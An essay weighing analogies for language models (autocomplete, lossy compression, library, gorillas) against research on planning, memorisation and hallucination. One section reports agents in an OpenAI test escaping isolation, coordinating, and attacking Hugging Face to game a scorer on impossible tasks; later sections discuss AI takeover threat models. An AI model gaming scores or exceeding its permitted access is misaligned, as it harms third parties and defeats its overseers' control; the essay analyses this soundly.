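The cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan makes a careful case for remembering that language models work by predicting the next token. When someone asks a model who first walked on the Moon, Shanahan says, they are really asking which words are likely to follow that question, given the statistics of human writing, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer. The model uses the same process to answer "the Shire" when asked where Frodo went after the ring was destroyed, even though that answer is about a novel rather than the real world. A user who forgets that the model is predicting likely words may trust a fluent reply that nothing has checked for accuracy.

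Shanahan distinguished the bare language model from the larger system around it. He didn't argue that such systems could never have beliefs or reason, and he thought talk of belief became more apt once a system could consult outside sources or act in the world. He also thought human feedback changes the question slightly, to which words that raters would approve of are likely to come next.

Tyler Austin Harper made a blunter version of the argument in The Atlantic in June 2025. Harper worried about people who treat chatbots as friends, therapists or spiritual guides, and thought they would be less likely to do so if they knew the systems write "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses". This is a good reason to tell people how the models are trained. A chatbot's affectionate message is poor evidence of affection, because developers can train a model to write such messages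 whether or not it feels any. But Harper also concluded that the models are not smart in any recognisably human sense, which needs evidence about what they can do.

### Replies from training and from levels

The journalist Kelsey Piper answered Harper in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), calling the phrase "highbrow misinformation", meaning claims that are rarely false as worded but leave readers with a false picture. She installed GPT-2 without any post-training and typed "who was the president in 1880". It continued the text as if it came from a history book, adding that this president was the first to resign under fire. When she told it to answer in iambic pentameter, it produced something about a Mrs Taylor's letters. A modern chatbot answers in verse, though the verse is mediocre. It can also write a deliberately unlikely sentence on request,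 which would be surprising if it could only produce the likeliest one.

Piper went too far in crediting almost all of a model's intelligent behaviour to post-training. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so her demonstration doesn't separate the effect of post-training from the effect of size. GPT-3 got nearly all its three-digit subtractions right with no post-training. A reader objected in the comments that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage, because fine-tuning only shifts the probabilities and most of the information was already in the base model. That is correct about the form of the output, but it leaves open what the shifted probabilities enable a system to do. Piper's other evidence concerned those abilities. While she wrote the column, Claude found and installed GPT-2 for her, read a screenshot of a crash in a video game she was having it modify, and fixed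 the fault.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander argued that calling an AI a "next-token predictor" confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction. According to predictive coding, a prominent theory in neuroscience, the brain also learns by constantly predicting what the senses will report next and correcting its errors. But a person doing a sum is thinking about carrying the one, not about reproduction or predicting sensory input. In the same way, Alexander argued, next-token prediction shaped the model but doesn't describe the steps the model goes through.

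Alexander's best example is a study by Anthropic researchers of how Claude predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, a task that is literally token prediction. To do this, Claude has to track how many characters the current line already contains. The researchers found that it represents this count as a position along a twisting curve in six-dimensional space, and compares it with the line width by rotating the curve. "It predicts the next token" is true of this mechanism, but someone who knew only that would not guess how it works.

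The argument shows that we can't infer from a model's training objective that it doesn't think. It doesn't show that the model does think, since a training objective could also produce something quite shallow, and a mechanism for counting characters is too little evidence for what Alexander calls "good, normal thinking". In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) object to the word "just" in "just next-token predictors". They sensibly put the burden of proof on people who use it, who rarely specify which capacity the models supposedly lack or give evidence that they lack it. Naming the capacity would let other people test for it.

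### Embers of autoregression

A comparison with evolution can also support the people Alexander was criticising. Humans have bad backs partly because their ancestors walked on four legs, and they overeat because fat and sugar used to be scarce. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that next-token prediction should leave similar traces in language models. If so, a model should do better when the right answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability should not matter.

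"Embers of Autoregression" includes a test of GPT-4 on the shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 12 is no harder to decode than a shift of 13, but a shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common on the internet, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

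| GPT-4's task | What varied | Accuracy in the likelier case | Accuracy in the less likely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Common or rare version of the rules | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a shift cipher | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

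GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when asked to multiply it by 7/5 and add 31. It counted 30 letters correctly but counted 29 letters as 30, a number that people write more often than 29.

These results are the best evidence that "autocomplete" is informative about behaviour, and they count against a suggestion of Piper's. She suggested that, for almost any task on a computer, the best way to predict what Claude will do is to ask what a very smart and motivated person would do. A person like that who had decoded one cipher would not fail at the next because its shift was less common. But the results don't fit the simplest reading of "autocomplete" either. A system that only guessed likely sentences would almost never decode an unlikely one, and GPT-4 did so 13 percent of the time.

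McCoy and colleagues chose to leave post-training for later work. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Its accuracy on the shift cipher was 47 percent for the least probable answers and 92 percent for the most probable. Even on the least probable answers, it did nearly as well as GPT-4 had done on easy ones. It scored 100 percent when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 percent when using the second letters, a rare variant on which earlier models did much worse.

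The effect was weaker in o1 but remained. The model used more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by starting every word with the letter "i", it did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. They concluded that fully explaining a system requires considering every kind of training it has had, and suggested that adding parts that don't involve probabilities, such as software that runs Python code, might remove the remaining errors.

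More recent research has found a related weakness in counting. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a representative leading model counted items almost perfectly up to 317 and then began to fail within a narrow range. Another model could count up to 89 copies of the letter "a" when they were separated by commas, but only 19 when they were separated by section signs. Someone who counts by adding one each time should do equally well with either separator. The result suggests that the models weren't using a fully general method, though it doesn't show that probability is responsible. Researchers also still use the shift cipher. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) asks small models to decode random letters, for which every shift is equally plausible, so any consistent preference for certain shifts must come from the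 model.

### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

"Next-token prediction" also suggests a system that never looks beyond the next word. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by studying how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have written six sensible words and only then looked for a rhyme, or it might have chosen the rhyme first and written a line to fit.

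The researchers used a method called circuit tracing. They built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", components that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept, and traced how these affected one another. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" in the original model, it changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit". When they added a planned word of their own, such as "green", in 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time.

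Training a model with a next-token loss doesn't prevent it from planning ahead. The model's calculations at a line break feed into its predictions for every later word, so training can favour calculations there that are useful only at the end of the next line.

The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other teams have since looked for planning in models that anyone can download, with mixed results.

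*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to produce "a" or "an" before it gets to "accountant". The two smallest models always produced "a". Only the largest reliably produced "an" when "an" was correct, and its features for "accountant" helped it do so. Amplifying the equivalent features in models that had produced the wrong article often corrected the mistake. On couplets, however, even the larger models mostly picked a rhyme early without shaping the rest of the line around it.

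Ma and Rui, in *Where’s the Plan?*, found information about the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models. Larger models had more of it, but only the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 depended on it when writing. *What’s the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planning in models with as few as one billion parameters. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, disagrees about models of roughly that size. When he replaced everything the model had computed at the line break with the equivalent from a poem with a different rhyme, the rhyme changed in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. He describes this as limiting the original finding rather than refuting it, because his models were hundreds of times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and his tools were less detailed.

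The experiments suggest that small models mostly don't plan ahead and that some larger ones plan a little. Planning a rhyme six words in advance is a modest achievement, but if this ability depends on size, a phone keyboard's small model is a particularly bad guide to whether larger models have it.

### A moved table and a very long proof

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that language models would never learn some things from text, such as that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down, so even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't know it. About a year later, GPT-4 could answer such questions easily.

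The podcast had put the answer into writing by then, so the original question is a poor test. But models also answer correctly when the table becomes a tray or a trolley and the object becomes a vase. LeCun was probably right that people seldom state the rule, but they write constantly about waiters, ships and removal vans, and a system has to get the rule right to predict those stories well. He had claimed that no amount of scale would be enough, so a single success refuted that claim. His broader view, that a machine needs more than text to act competently in the physical world, is a separate claim.

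LeCun later offered a more mathematical argument against systems that write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, then an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With one fatal error per thousand tokens, an answer of 10,000 tokens would come out right about once in 22,000 attempts. Apply the same formula to the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, allowing one chance in a million of a fatal mistake per line:

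(1 − 10⁻⁶)^17,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹⁷ ≈ 1 in 24 million

where the e on the right is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The formula is correct, but it assumes that nothing ever catches an error. Alpöge and Claude were writing in Lean, which rejects a faulty step, and whoever wrote the step can then try again. Post-training on checked tasks also rewards a model for noticing its own mistakes. The formula makes long reasoning look impossible because it describes someone who writes in ink and never rereads.

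The Riemann proof was one of several such results. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, along with a version in Lean. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude with a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026) that a formal version had passed computer proof checkers.

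Like the Riemann proof, these proofs were new, so recall can't explain them. If they recombine known techniques, so do most proofs by people. "No reasoning" and "no novelty" have failed as predictions about what the systems can produce. The proofs don't show what next-token prediction could achieve alone, because the systems also had post-training and could have their work checked. They also don't rule out odd failures on simple tasks, since leading models were still miscounting rows of letters in the year that AI settled these problems.

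### Agents with a score to reach

An incident in July 2026 makes it hard to maintain that an AI system isn't trying to achieve anything because it only continues text. OpenAI was running large numbers of AI agents through a cybersecurity test when many of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reconstructs what happened.

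About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents with those tasks looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Agents took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, adds in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

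In a practical sense, a system has a goal if it keeps working towards the same result and tries another route when one fails. The agents did this for days. Their actions on real computers do the same damage even if they were only continuing the kind of story in which hackers find each other and team up, though that may explain the tone of some messages.

The evidence about the agents' motives is less certain than the evidence about the attack. It comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, and the investigators analysed more than a thousand very long transcripts using AI agents that they called often unreliable. A model's account of itself can also be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described carrying the one, but inside the model, one set of features had computed the approximate total while another computed the last digit.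 In the Hugging Face case, though, the agents' stated reasons match their earlier behaviour, since most of their collective projects before the attack were also attempts to fool the scorer.

Shanahan's advice to remember what a model was trained to do is useful here if it covers all of the training. Someone who thinks only of pretraining will consider which words are likely to come next and see no reason for an agent to care about a scorer. But reinforcement learning on checked tasks also trains the model to produce words that lead to a passing score. The investigators didn't examine the agents' training, so nobody can be sure that it caused the attack. Still, developers who reward a system for passing tests have reason to expect it to sometimes look for a way to pass without doing the work.

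## The compressed copy and the library

"Autocomplete" describes how a language model learns to write, while two other analogies describe what it keeps from its training text. The model is a blurry copy of the internet in one and a new kind of library in the other. Whether either analogy fits depends partly on how much text a model can hold, which researchers have tried to measure. Most models hold very little of their training text word for word, but some hold a few famous books almost whole.

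### The photocopier that changed the numbers

In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan on a Xerox machine. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but on the copy all three were 14.13. The machine scanned each page and compressed the scan to save space. Its software treated the three labels as similar enough to store only one and print it three times.

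In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang likened ChatGPT to a lossy compressed copy of the web's text. Compression is lossless if you can get the original back exactly, as with a zip file, and lossy if you get back only an approximation, as with JPEG, the usual format for photographs. Chiang asked readers to imagine that they were about to lose the internet forever and wanted to keep a copy of its text on a server with only 1 percent of the space needed. They would have to use lossy compression, storing statistical regularities in place of the words. They could not search the copy for an exact quotation, but they could ask it questions and get the gist of the original text.

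Chiang meant the comparison to explain why ChatGPT rephrases its sources and makes things up. He called invented facts compression artifacts, like the wrong room sizes on the copied plan. The builders would have distrusted a smudged number, but the wrong numbers were printed clearly. He also thought the rephrasing made ChatGPT look cleverer than it was, because we give students credit for putting a lesson in their own words. A program that only quoted web pages would have impressed people much less.

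A JPEG gets worse each time someone resaves it, so Chiang predicted that OpenAI would try to keep chatbots' writing out of GPT-4's training data. He said the analogy would no longer hold if models began to write text good enough to train new models on. Developers now train on such text in enormous quantities, including the roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens that the K2-Horizon team produced. By Chiang's test, the analogy at least partly fails. One reason may be that developers filter and check what models write before training on it, which adds information, while resaving a JPEG adds none.

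### Libraries, markets and bureaucracies

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, who had earlier compared markets to shoggoths, developed the second image with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), they argued that people were wrong to think of large models mainly as intelligent agents. They compared the models to inventions that let people use what other people know. Writing, print and libraries pass information on, while markets and bureaucracies also condense it. For example, a price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, so a builder can respond to a shortage of copper without hearing about the strike that caused it.

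Farrell and colleagues borrowed Chiang's phrase and called language models "lossy JPEGs" of their training data, much as a price is a lossy summary of an economy. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

They wanted to shift the debate from superintelligence to questions such as who profits from the models and whether culture will become more uniform. They didn't mean that AI was unimportant, since print helped bring about the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, and a summary can do great harm through what it leaves out. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to housing.

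### Why a better predictor makes a shorter file

The link between language models and compression is exact. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, explain it using a method called arithmetic coding, which works if the sender and receiver of a text both have the same model:

1. The sender takes the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all the possible first tokens, giving likelier tokens wider shares.
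2. The sender keeps the share that belongs to the actual token, divides it up in the same way for the next token, and continues to the end of the text.
3. The sender transmits a short binary number that lies inside the last remaining share. The receiver runs the same model and retraces the divisions to recover the text.

Well-predicted text leaves a wide final interval, and it takes fewer digits to pick out a number inside a wide interval than a narrow one. A token to which the model gave probability p costs about −log₂ p bits. Here is the cost of the last word of "Seven plus eight is fifteen" for two models:

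Half-trained model: p = 0.20, so −log₂ 0.20 ≈ 2.3 bits
Model that can add: p = 0.99, so −log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.01 bits

Apart from the base of the logarithm, this is the same quantity as the pretraining loss, so training a model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text.

Delétang and colleagues tried this on a gigabyte of Wikipedia. The common program gzip reduced it to 32.3 percent of its size, while Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, reduced it to 8.3 percent. But the receiver also needs a copy of Chinchilla, which takes up 140 gigabytes, so the method saves space overall only for someone sending far more text.

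Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, but it also compressed pieces of photographs better than PNG and recorded speech better than FLAC, formats designed to compress images and audio. A JPEG of one photograph doesn't help compress another, so in this respect a language model is more like the software that makes JPEGs than like a JPEG.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that a chatbot's answer, unlike a compressed photograph, usually has no definite original to depart from, and many wordings would do equally well. Chiang had allowed for this by separating harmless rewording from fabrication, but he wasn't sure that developers could get rid of the fabrication and keep the rewording.

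### One bit for every page

To find out how much a model can store, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on strings of random tokens. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The researchers measured how many bits each trained model saved in compressing its own training data, and counted this as the amount it had stored. Given more and more data, the models levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold

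8 × 10⁹ parameters × 3.6 bits = 2.88 × 10¹⁰ bits = 3.6 gigabytes

Meta trained its Llama 3 model of that size on about 15 trillion tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an average of 3.94 characters per token for English, and an English character normally takes up one byte. The training text therefore came to roughly

15 × 10¹² tokens × 3.94 bytes ≈ 59 terabytes

which is about 16,000 times what the model can hold. A typical JPEG is about a tenth of the size of the uncompressed picture, and Chiang imagined a ratio of 100 to 1. The model has room for one bit per 520 tokens, or the answer to a single yes-or-no question about each page it read.

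Larger models have much more room for each page:

| Model | Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | Training text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 3.6 GB | 59 TB | 16,000 to 1 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 32 GB | 59 TB | 1,900 to 1 |
| K2-Horizon (largest model) | 169 GB | 59 TB | 350 to 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (Pro version) | 720 GB | 130 TB | 180 to 1 |

Chiang's guess was far too low for the small model but within a factor of two for the largest.

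All these ratios are rough. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most 20 million parameters, so even the figure for 8 billion parameters assumes that the pattern holds in a model 400 times larger. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which models memorising random labels stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter. At that rate, the first ratio would be more than 70,000 to 1. But ordinary text is redundant. If software can losslessly compress it to 8.3 percent of its size, the small model is short of space by a factor of about 1,400, and DeepSeek-V4 by only about 15. Morris and colleagues give the size of Llama 3's training text as 7 terabytes, but that would be half a byte per token, too little for uncompressed English.

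On any of these figures, the models can't hold all their training text, so they have to rely on something shorter. A good example from Chiang is a file of a million worked sums. The best way to compress it is probably to write a calculator program, which can also do sums that were never in the file. In the same way, a compressor that encodes some physics can leave out much of the content of physics pages.

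Morris and colleagues saw a shift of this kind when they trained models on real text. With small amounts, the models memorised individual passages. Their predictions of unseen text started to improve only once there was more training text than they could store. The researchers suggest that a model that can't store every passage separately has to store what passages have in common. A lookup table can't do this because it only stores separate entries.

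Chiang doubted that ChatGPT had got this far, because GPT-3 correctly added or subtracted five-digit numbers only about 10 percent of the time. He concluded that it had picked up a superficial approximation of arithmetic without learning to carry the one. That was a fair reading of GPT-3, whose errors show that limited space doesn't guarantee that training will find the right rule. But it was a poor guide to later models, which have helped to produce proofs that were nowhere on the web.

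### Books that models hold almost whole

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that both sides in AI copyright lawsuits describe language models too simply. Authors have called the models giant copy machines, while companies have said that they contain only statistical correlations. The researchers tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly, counting a passage as memorised if this probability was at least one in a thousand.

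Passages almost never come near that threshold by chance, low as it may seem. When the researchers tested a novel published after Llama 3.1's training, no passage except the copyright notice and some popular quotations reached a probability of even one in a quadrillion.

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had memorised only about 0.6 percent of passages sampled from Books3. But that average concealed huge differences between books:

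| Book | Share covered by memorised passages |
|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96% |
| *The Alchemist* | 49% |
| *Sandman Slim* | less than 0.4% |

The model had also memorised practically all of *1984*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it wrote out a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. Chiang had said that anyone looking for an exact sequence would find only an approximation, which is wrong for a few books.

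Even at a ratio of 1,900 to 1, a model can still memorise some books. *Harry Potter* is about 100,000 tokens long, or 394 kilobytes. Compressed to a tenth of that size, it would take up about 1/800,000 of the model's capacity. Memorising a book also reduces the training loss more if its sentences recur often. People quote popular books all over the web, and several models from different companies had memorised the same famous passages from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*.

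Popularity only partly explains what a model memorises. Models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised only about 4 and 6 percent of *The Alchemist*. Developers' choices also affect memorisation, such as whether to remove duplicates from the training data, and researchers don't fully understand why a model stores one text and not another.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards that are supposed to stop them from reciting books. But in *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 77 percent of *Harry Potter* from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70 percent from xAI's Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguards. Their experiments covered eleven books still in copyright, and most recovered 10 percent or less of the book.

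Some higher figures are less reliable. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that models with extra training on novels could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of some other books. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that the paper counted any match of five words, while researchers normally require about 37. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, so a model could have rebuilt short phrases from words it had just read. Cooper worked on both studies described above and so has a stake in how memorisation is measured, but the objection is convincing. In 24 of its 243 results, the paper counted between 20 and 51 percent of a book as memorised even though the model never produced more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was asked about. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches,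 which run to hundreds of words, are genuine.

The library analogy errs in the opposite direction from the JPEG, by overstating how much a model retains. A library keeps every book word for word, but a model retains only a few popular books that way and little more than the gist of most others. If someone asks about an obscure book, a librarian can fetch it or say that the library doesn't have it, whereas a model may describe the book even if it retained little of it.

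### When a model doesn't know the answer

Both analogies imply that models will invent facts. Chiang reasoned that if an algorithm discards 99 percent of a text and then reconstructs it, we should expect much of the result to be fabricated. Farrell and colleagues called the problem endemic because the models "have no conception of truth and falsity", but said developers could take practical steps to reduce it.

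The prediction was right, but models differ far more than the images suggest. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and, among those a model doesn't answer correctly, measures how often it guessed wrongly instead of admitting that it didn't know. This "hallucination rate" was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026). It was 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026).

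These rates are the share of false answers among only the questions a model doesn't know. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. On the other 40, the first, with a rate of 59 percent, would give about 24 false answers, and the second, with a rate of 4 percent, would give about two. Both have lost the same amount of information, but the second is much safer to consult.

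Compression helps explain why a model lacks a fact, but not how it responds when asked for that fact. A program that opens a JPEG has to give every pixel some colour, whereas a language model can write "I don't know". Developers can use post-training to reward or discourage that answer, so their choices probably account for much of the difference between 4 and 59 percent. The models may also differ in size, and Artificial Analysis ran them at different effort settings, so the figures don't isolate the effect of training.

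The low rates also make it harder to say that models generate text with no regard for truth. A model needs some internal signal of which questions it can answer correctly if it is to decline nearly every question it would get wrong and still answer the others. Farrell and colleagues could reply that such a signal falls well short of a conception of truth. But either image would lead someone to expect every model to make up answers, and some models now rarely do.

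### A library that acts

AI agents can work for days without anyone asking them a further question, and in July 2026 about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The library analogy wouldn't lead anyone to expect this, because a library does nothing until a reader comes in.

In 2025, Farrell and colleagues described an intelligent agent as something that acts on a changing world, revises its beliefs as evidence comes in and devises new goals. They saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do this someday, since brains do. But they thought large models were a fundamentally different kind of thing, and that more data and computing power wouldn't turn them into agents. They argued that people see agents in chatbots much as people treat markets and states as if they were people. They pointed out that even the newest reasoning models usually start from a conversation with a human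 user.

Farrell and Shalizi have kept to this position. In an August 2025 follow-up, quoted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell granted that the models had improved but still preferred to set aside talk of a coming superintelligence. In *AI as Social Technology*, from May 2026, he and Shalizi again reject the idea that large models are on their way to becoming agents with their own motives, calling it a "category error".

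The Hugging Face attack came two months later and is hard to reconcile with this position. The agents did much of what Farrell and colleagues had said an intelligent agent does, including taking up a project that nobody had given them. Farrell and Shalizi could answer that people had set the test and the agents were only trying to pass it. They could also say that their claim was about making models bigger, while developers had added reinforcement learning and access to tools. The second answer is reasonable, but it means the claim no longer covers the systems companies deploy.

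Bureaucracies are a better comparison for agents than libraries are. A tax office can pursue the same aim for decades without any one person directing it, and it sometimes does things that nobody inside it wanted. Farrell and colleagues stressed that societies had to build institutions, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks, to restrain earlier technologies of this kind, so their view is less reassuring about agents than the word "library" suggests. But the comparison with bureaucracies understates how fast agents can act. An office works no faster than its staff, who can object or resign, whereas the agents in OpenAI's test coordinated with one another without any people taking part.

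## Gorillas, a country of geniuses and electricity

Parrots, JPEGs and libraries are all less capable than the people who use them. Other analogies are about how powerful AI will become, and most of these make it look large by comparing it to a species above our own, a nation of brilliant workers or a weapon that could destroy civilisation. The comparison with electricity makes AI look important but slow. Each analogy depends on a quantity, such as a ratio between minds, a number of workers or a number of years, and people who use the analogy seldom state it.

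### Gorillas and ants

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell described the "gorilla problem". Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do with their forests. Russell asked whether humans could stay in control in a world with machines much more intelligent than themselves.

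The physicist Stephen Hawking compared humans to ants when he answered questions about AI on Reddit in 2015. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably has nothing against ants, he said, but will still flood an anthill that is in the way. He meant that the danger from AI lies not in malice but in great competence combined with goals that differ from ours.

An ant's brain has roughly 250,000 nerve cells and a human brain about 86 billion, some 340,000 times as many. Hawking's ant analogy illustrates harm without malice very well, but such harm doesn't require a gap that large. China's government moved more than a million people to make way for the Three Gorges Dam, and they were as intelligent as the engineers. The gap does affect what the victims can do, since people can protest, sue or negotiate and ants can't. The analogy therefore gives no reason to think that people would be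 helpless.

Russell's comparison leaves out how long humans took to gain power over gorillas. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for nearly all that time people had brains about as large as ours without threatening gorillas with extinction. They became a threat once they had guns, chainsaws and a population in the billions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that human intelligence is special because people master tools, not because of human biology. This history fits their view. If they are right, we should compare AI with people who also have AI, not with people without it.

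But AI systems can also accumulate knowledge and cooperate, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. The history of humans and gorillas suggests that intelligence alone doesn't bring control quickly. It doesn't suggest that only humans can gain control by working together.

Gorillas also had no say in what humans became, whereas developers choose how to train a system, can test it and can decline to release it. Russell's book later proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. The gorilla comparison shows why someone might want such machines, but it isn't evidence about whether anyone can build them.

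### The line from mouse to Einstein

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky drew intelligence as a line with a mouse at one end, then a chimpanzee, then a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein. He argued that the last two, which we usually think of as far apart, are almost at the same point on a line that includes mice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar line in *Superintelligence* (2014), and in a 2015 talk he compared AI to a train that would probably rush through "Humanville Station".

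If AI moves along the line at a steady or increasing speed, and the human range is short, AI will go from worse than nearly everyone to better than everyone in very little time. In that case, people who wait to prepare until AI reaches an average person's level will be too late.

The time AI takes to cross the human range has varied by skill. Programs that could play a full game of chess appeared in the late 1950s and lost to beginners, and a computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, about forty years later. Mathematics went much faster. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei recalled in January 2026 that AI had struggled with elementary school arithmetic three years earlier. Before the end of 2026, Claude and a mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky's line would have been a good guide to mathematics but not to chess, and the drawing doesn't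 show whether other skills will follow the path of mathematics or chess.

Ranking AI and people on a single line also requires a unit of measurement. Boaz Barak, who criticised the argument from brain size, points out in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* that chess has the Elo rating, which is calculated from a player's results against others and predicts fairly well who will beat whom. Nobody can rank mathematicians that way, because each of the best can prove theorems that the others can't. Barak expects a long period in which neither AI nor people are better overall.

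Brain size is a particularly poor measure of capability. An African elephant has about three times as many nerve cells as a person, mostly in a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, yet people are more capable. The number of connections is no better a measure. A human brain with 10¹¹ cells and a thousand connections each has about 10¹⁴ connections, roughly sixty times the 1.6 trillion parameters in the Pro version of DeepSeek-V4. That ratio would wrongly place the model far below a chimpanzee.

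Barak gives a rough estimate of how long the period of mixed abilities might last. Suppose the hardest human skill takes 10ˣ times as much computing power to match as the easiest, and that the computing power available for a given price doubles every two years. A tenfold increase then takes

2 years × log₂ 10 ≈ 6.6 years

so the period lasts about 7*x* years, or some twenty years if *x* is 3. But developers have also been spending more. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold each year. At that rate a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half, and the twenty years shrink to less than five, for as long as developers can keep raising their budgets.

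Barak's objection weakens the idea that AI will soon be better than people at everything. It does much less to weaken the worry behind the gorilla analogy, because a system that was superhuman at hacking and planning could be dangerous even if it still miscounted letters. Barak also has no doubt that someone will eventually build an AI that resembles an individual creature with its own goals, but he doubts that most strong AIs will be like that. This is a good reason not to picture all of AI as a new species, though even a few such systems might be enough to be dangerous.

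### A country of geniuses in a datacenter

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used a different analogy and, unusually, attached numbers to it. He imagined a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which could do anything a person can do remotely with a computer and work alone for days or weeks. The machines that trained it could then run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

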